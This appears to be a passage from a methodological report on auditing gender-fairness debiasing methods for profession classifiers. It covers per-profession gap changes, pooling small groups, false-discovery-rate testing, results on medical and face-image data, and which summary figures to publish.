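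Of the four professions whose gap widened, only architects have an interval that excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The change for dentists is about as large as the change from a rerun without debiasing. The change for physicians is about eight times the typical change between such reruns, but the interval still includes zero because INLP's results vary much more than the original classifier's. Comparing changes only with reruns without debiasing is therefore too lenient a test for an unstable method, so the table needs columns for both the rerun change and the interval.

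As with painters under the equal-opportunity adjustment, the published size for professors grew although the gap between the average rates shrank.

Among rappers, the women's rate rose by 6.3 points, which is about two women out of 34, and the men's rate fell by the same amount. The interval for this apparent improvement is far from zero, but we can't tell from the agreement between the five runs whether it would hold for another 34 female rappers.

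### Small professions

The simplest way to handle small professions is to exclude those below a minimum count. A true positive rate of 70% measured on 100 people has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so even a minimum of 100 women and 100 men is lenient. In Bias in Bios, that minimum would exclude six professions: rapper, DJ, yoga teacher, paralegal, interior designer and dietitian.

Those six make up 3% of the biographies, but before debiasing they contributed 51% of the sum of squares behind the overall gap. Leaving them out would hide many of the worst gaps. *Balancing the Scales* also trained and tested an ordinary classifier on only the eight professions with at least 1,000 women and 1,000 men in the test data. The gap score was 8.3 points, compared with 16.4 for all 28. The score is lower partly because choosing among eight professions is easier, but a reader who saw only that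 figure would greatly underestimate the gap across all 28.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in medicine. It divides 5,000 diabetes patients by gender, age and ethnicity into 32 groups, nearly half of which have fewer than 25 patients. Researchers usually drop such small groups or merge them into an "other" category, so harm to them goes unnoticed.

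Labeling professions that fall below a minimum count works better than removing them. Each one stays in the table with its counts and wide interval, marked as too small to judge alone.

Partial pooling goes further and borrows information from the other professions. Write $d_p$ for the measured change in a profession's gap, $s_p$ for its standard error, $m$ for the average change over all professions, and $\tau$ for the standard deviation of the true changes around that average. The pooled estimate is

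$$\hat{d}_p=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_p^2}\,(d_p-m).$$

The fraction is close to 1 for large professions, whose estimates stay near their measured changes, and close to 0 for small ones, whose estimates move most of the way to the average. Researchers can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured changes, much as Lum and colleagues correct their measure of disparity.

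Under INLP the average change was −3.5 points. If $\tau$ is 4 points and the standard error is 8 points for rappers and 2 for architects, the estimate for rappers moves from −10.1 to −4.8, a much smaller improvement. The estimate for architects moves from +4.7 to +3.0.

As the result for architects shows, when a method usually helps, pooling understates the harm it does in some professions, and more so in smaller ones. The changes also varied with the gender balance of professions, and the average of all professions is a poor guide when changes follow a pattern like this.

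Herlihy and colleagues reduce this problem by pooling towards a prediction instead of a single average. They fit a regression that predicts each group's result from its characteristics, with a separate term for each full combination of characteristics so that a group can depart from the general pattern. A penalty keeps these terms small unless the data support larger ones. On two real data sets and several partly artificial ones, this method was considerably more accurate than measuring each group alone, especially for small groups.

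For professions, the predictors could be the gap before debiasing and the share of women. With only 28 professions, the regression can't support many more predictors. The table should still show the unpooled figures, so readers can see how much of an estimate comes from the other rows.

Pooling can also draw on other organisations' data. *SureMap* (2024) considers several clients who buy the same model and each test it on their own data. Two recruiters who each have data on 30 female rappers could learn more by pooling it than either could alone.

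### Twenty-eight tests at once

With 28 tests, one or two apparent increases may be due to chance. The earlier calculation for the equal-opportunity adjustment used a threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely. A less strict method limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of false alarms among the professions the researcher flags.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, apply this to groups of people. They estimate each group's standard error by resampling and turn it into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real problem. They then use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. To keep false alarms to about 10% of the flags among 28 professions, a researcher looks for the largest $k$ for which

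$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{28}\times 0.10,$$

and flags the $k$ professions with the smallest p-values.

Cherian and Candès tried this on COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. They grouped 6,781 people by combinations of race, sex and age, and flagged groups whose false alarm rate was more than five points above average. These included nearly every group under 25. A comparison by race alone would not have shown this.

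The procedure has been proven to work in large samples when the groups don't overlap, as with professions, because each biography has only one label. The proof accounts for chance differences in whose biographies are in the test data. It doesn't cover randomness in training, which affects all the professions at once, so the researcher has to deal with that separately, for example by repeating the test on several training runs.

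For the equal-opportunity adjustment, for example, dividing each increase in gap size by the standard error given earlier yields p-values below 0.001 for psychologists, physicians, software engineers, architects and professors. The sixth-smallest p-value is 0.033, for pastors. This is above the limit of 6/28 × 0.10, or 0.021, so the procedure flags only the first five professions. An ordinary 5% test would also have flagged pastors.

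The gap for pastors clearly moved, from 6.3 points in men's favour to 18.3 points in women's. But its size grew by only 12.0 points, with a standard error of 6.5, so it is much more certain that the gap changed direction than that it grew. If we count only the gaps whose size clearly increased, the adjustment widened five rather than six.

Pairing doesn't help when a gap reverses direction. Errors that affect both measurements cancel in the subtraction if the gap keeps its direction, but they add up if it reverses, which widens the interval for the change in the gap's size.

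Professors are on the list despite an increase of only 1.9 points because there are so many of them. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) argue in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* that auditors should test whether a disparity exceeds an amount fixed in advance, rather than whether it is exactly zero. With a tolerance of two points, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags psychologists, physicians, software engineers and architects, but no longer professors.

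One of the tests that Tang and colleagues offer protects against false accusations, so it suits a published claim that a method did harm. The others miss fewer real problems but raise more false alarms near the limit, which suits a developer who is still looking for things to fix. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also describes a test for values above or below an acceptable range. A researcher could use it on the signed gap to catch large shifts towards either gender.

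### Eleven worsened professions can mean very different things

The share of professions whose gap widened doesn't show how much each gap grew or how many people are in each profession. The next table adds both, using gaps from Zhu and colleagues and counts from *Balancing the Scales*. The last row shows their preliminary experiment that combined augmentation with INLP.

| Method | Worsened professions | Average widening in them (points) | Largest widening (points) | People in them | People where the gap widened by over 2 points |
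|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity adjustment | 11 (39%) | 7.4 | 22.3 | 59% | 20% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 11 (39%) | 0.7 | 1.7 | 38% | 0% |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 11 (39%) | 0.5 | 1.4 | 56% | 0% |
| INLP | 4 (14%) | 2.1 | 4.7 | 46% | 12% |
| Augmentation with INLP | 7 (25%) | 1.4 | 7.5 | 52% | 3% |

The same share of professions got worse under the first three methods, but the average widening under the equal-opportunity adjustment was more than ten times that under either of the others. The average is the sum of the eleven increases divided by eleven, and the sums are 81.2 points for the adjustment, 7.4 for decoupled classifiers and 6.0 for augmentation. One extreme case can distort an average, but the median increase is also much larger for the adjustment, at 6.6 points compared with 0.4 for each of the other two.

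INLP worsened the gap in the fewest professions, but those professions contain 46% of the people. The percentages for De-Arteaga and colleagues' data set give the same total: professors make up 29.8% of the biographies, physicians 10.35%, dentists 3.68% and architects 2.55%.

That 46% could easily change, because professors make up about two thirds of it and their gap grew by only a quarter of a point. Comparing the average rates instead of the published sizes counts professors as improved and lowers the figure to 16%. It also lowers the figure for augmentation from 56% to 26%.

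Leaving out professors moves decoupled classifiers from the lowest share of people in worsened professions to the highest. Of the remaining people, 54% are in worsened professions under decoupled classifiers, 41% under the equal-opportunity adjustment, 37% under augmentation and 23% under INLP. With professors included, the share for decoupled classifiers would have been much higher if the gap for professors had not shrunk by a hundredth of a point.

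Weighting by people therefore makes sense only with a minimum size of change, as in the last column. Any minimum is partly arbitrary. If it were one point instead of two, the figure for the equal-opportunity adjustment would rise from 20% to 53%, again because of professors. Researchers should choose the minimum before they see the results, or report the figures for more than one.

The columns can rank methods differently, as the combination of augmentation and INLP shows. It widened the gap in seven professions, compared with four for INLP alone, but far fewer people were in a profession whose gap grew by more than two points. This is mainly because the gap for physicians grew by 0.5 points instead of 3.5. The gap for architects grew from 1.9 to 9.4 points. INLP alone found more architects of both genders, while the combination found fewer, with the rate down by 13 points for men and 6 for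 women. Which method is better depends on whether the user cares more about many small increases or one large one.

People in a profession whose gap widened also didn't necessarily lose out themselves. Multiplying the increase in the gap by the number of people of the gender with the lower recognition rate gives a closer estimate. For INLP, this comes to about 165 male physicians, 90 male architects, 33 female professors and 2 male dentists in the test data, or 290 people in total. For psychologists under the equal-opportunity adjustment, it comes to about 635 women. These are the numbers of additional people the classifier would have to recognise to bring each gap back to its old size. Working out how many people lost recognition requires the two rates.

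### What the share is good for

The share of professions where the gap widened shows how evenly a debiasing method works. If the overall gap shrinks and nearly every profession improves, a user can expect the method to help in most professions. But if two fifths of professions get worse despite the smaller overall gap, the average is a poor guide to any one profession, and a user interested in psychologists, for example, needs to check the result for that profession.

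The risk that the method will widen the gap in a given profession depends heavily on the gap at the start, so it would be a mistake to read 39% as the risk for each profession. Half of the 28 professions started with a gap below 7 points.

| Method | Widened among the 14 smaller gaps | Widened among the 14 larger gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity adjustment | 9 | 2 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 5 | 6 |
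| Counterfactual data augmentation | 8 | 3 |
| INLP | 3 | 1 |
| Augmentation with INLP | 6 | 1 |

For a profession with a large gap, the overall improvement is a fairly good guide to what happened in that profession under every method except decoupled classifiers, which had little effect anyway. For a profession with a small gap, the equal-opportunity adjustment was more likely to widen the gap than to narrow it. Some of this pattern is mechanical, because a gap near zero has little room to shrink and a gap that was small by luck tends to look larger when measured again. Even so, an architecture firm has reason to be wary, while the table offers some reassurance to a hospital that recruits surgeons.

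Zhu and colleagues treat a high pass rate on their criteria as a sign of robustness. The share of professions whose gender gap widened could serve as a similar sign, but only for the classifier and data that produced it.

### Uneven results on other data

Two papers from 2026 tested how well debiasing methods carry over. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) built a toolkit of twelve debiasing techniques that users can apply, alone or in combination, to seven types of model. They first tested the techniques on artificial medical datasets, each containing a bias that one of the techniques was designed to correct. On average, the techniques reduced the disparities in these datasets, and combinations reduced them about twice as much as single techniques.

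They then used real records of 11,160 patients with an irregular heartbeat to predict who would have a stroke within two years. They trained the models on patients in six US states and tested them on patients from five other states and later years. The researchers used the equalized odds difference, which covers both true positive and false positive rates, to measure disparities between groups defined by race and gender. Only 22.3% of runs with a single technique and 26.2% of runs with a combination reduced this difference. On average, it grew by 0.07 with a single technique and 0.16 with a combination, on a scale from 0 to 1.

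Part of this may be noise. About 15% of the 2,383 test patients had a stroke, so the true positive rates for all the groups together are based on about 350 people. The runs also aren't independent, because they share the same patients and a technique that fails with one model may well fail with a similar one. But chance alone would make about half of the runs look better, so it can't easily explain why roughly three quarters of them failed to improve. Some combinations of technique and model did work. One reduced the disparity of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, from 0.063 to 0.014 with hardly any loss of accuracy.

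The study counts the runs that got worse, not the professions, but it also reports the average change. Combinations succeeded slightly more often than single techniques, but they tended to fail much more badly when they did fail, which the share alone would not show.

Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, audited programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. They grouped the photographs by characteristics such as race, age and lighting, set a minimum group size, and measured how far accuracy in the worst group fell below overall accuracy. They then applied six debiasing strategies and repeated the audit with the same groups. Keeping the groups fixed matters because redrawing them afterwards can hide a problem.

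With two models and three data sets, this produced 36 comparisons, and the gap widened in 10 of them. It widened in 7 of the 12 comparisons on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and in 3 of the 24 on the other two data sets. CelebA had the smallest gaps to begin with, between 7 and 9 points, compared with 19 to 27 on the others. The gap therefore widened most often where it started smallest, which resembles the pattern for professions.

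One strategy, Group DRO, trains the model to do better on whichever group it currently performs worst on. With one model, it narrowed the gap from 26.4 to 16.7 points on the UTKFace data set but widened it from 7.5 to 9.0 on CelebA. Another strategy, which gives more weight to rare groups, narrowed the gap in all six of its comparisons, though once by only 0.2 points. Aslam and colleagues used a single random seed, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

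A developer who applies a method to new data therefore has to repeat the whole breakdown on that data. If only a small share of groups got worse on Bias in Bios, that is a reason to try the method, but it can't replace the new breakdown.

### What to publish beside the overall gap

A paper that compares ten methods can't print 28 rows for each in its main text, and few readers would study them. A few summary figures would cover most of what the overall gap leaves out. The table gives these figures for two of the methods, with a tolerance of two points.

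| Figure | INLP | Equal-opportunity adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.89 → 78.14 | 79.89 → 72.81 |
| Overall gap (points) | 15.65 → 12.11 | 15.65 → 11.98 |
| Worsened professions | 4 of 28 | 11 of 28 |
| Widened by more than 2 points | 2 | 6 |
| Largest widening (points) | Architect, 4.7 | Psychologist, 22.3 |
| People in professions widened by more than 2 points | 12% | 20% |
| Professions with fewer than 100 women or men tested | 6 | 6 |
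| Worsened professions in a rerun without debiasing | Not published | Not published |

The overall gaps of the two methods differ by 0.13 points, so a paper that reported nothing else would make the methods look equal. The next few rows are enough to distinguish them. The row on small professions shows how many results are too uncertain to use alone, and the last row would provide a baseline for the count of worsened professions.

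The full table, with the counts and both true positive rates for every profession, belongs in an appendix or a data file. Han and colleagues already ask for the size of each group in their checklist. Researchers could also share a file that lists, for each person in the test data, the actual profession, the recorded gender, and the predicted profession before and after debiasing in each run. Others could then do the paired resampling themselves, choose their own tolerance, and see which professions a method predicts for the physicians and surgeons it no longer classifies correctly.
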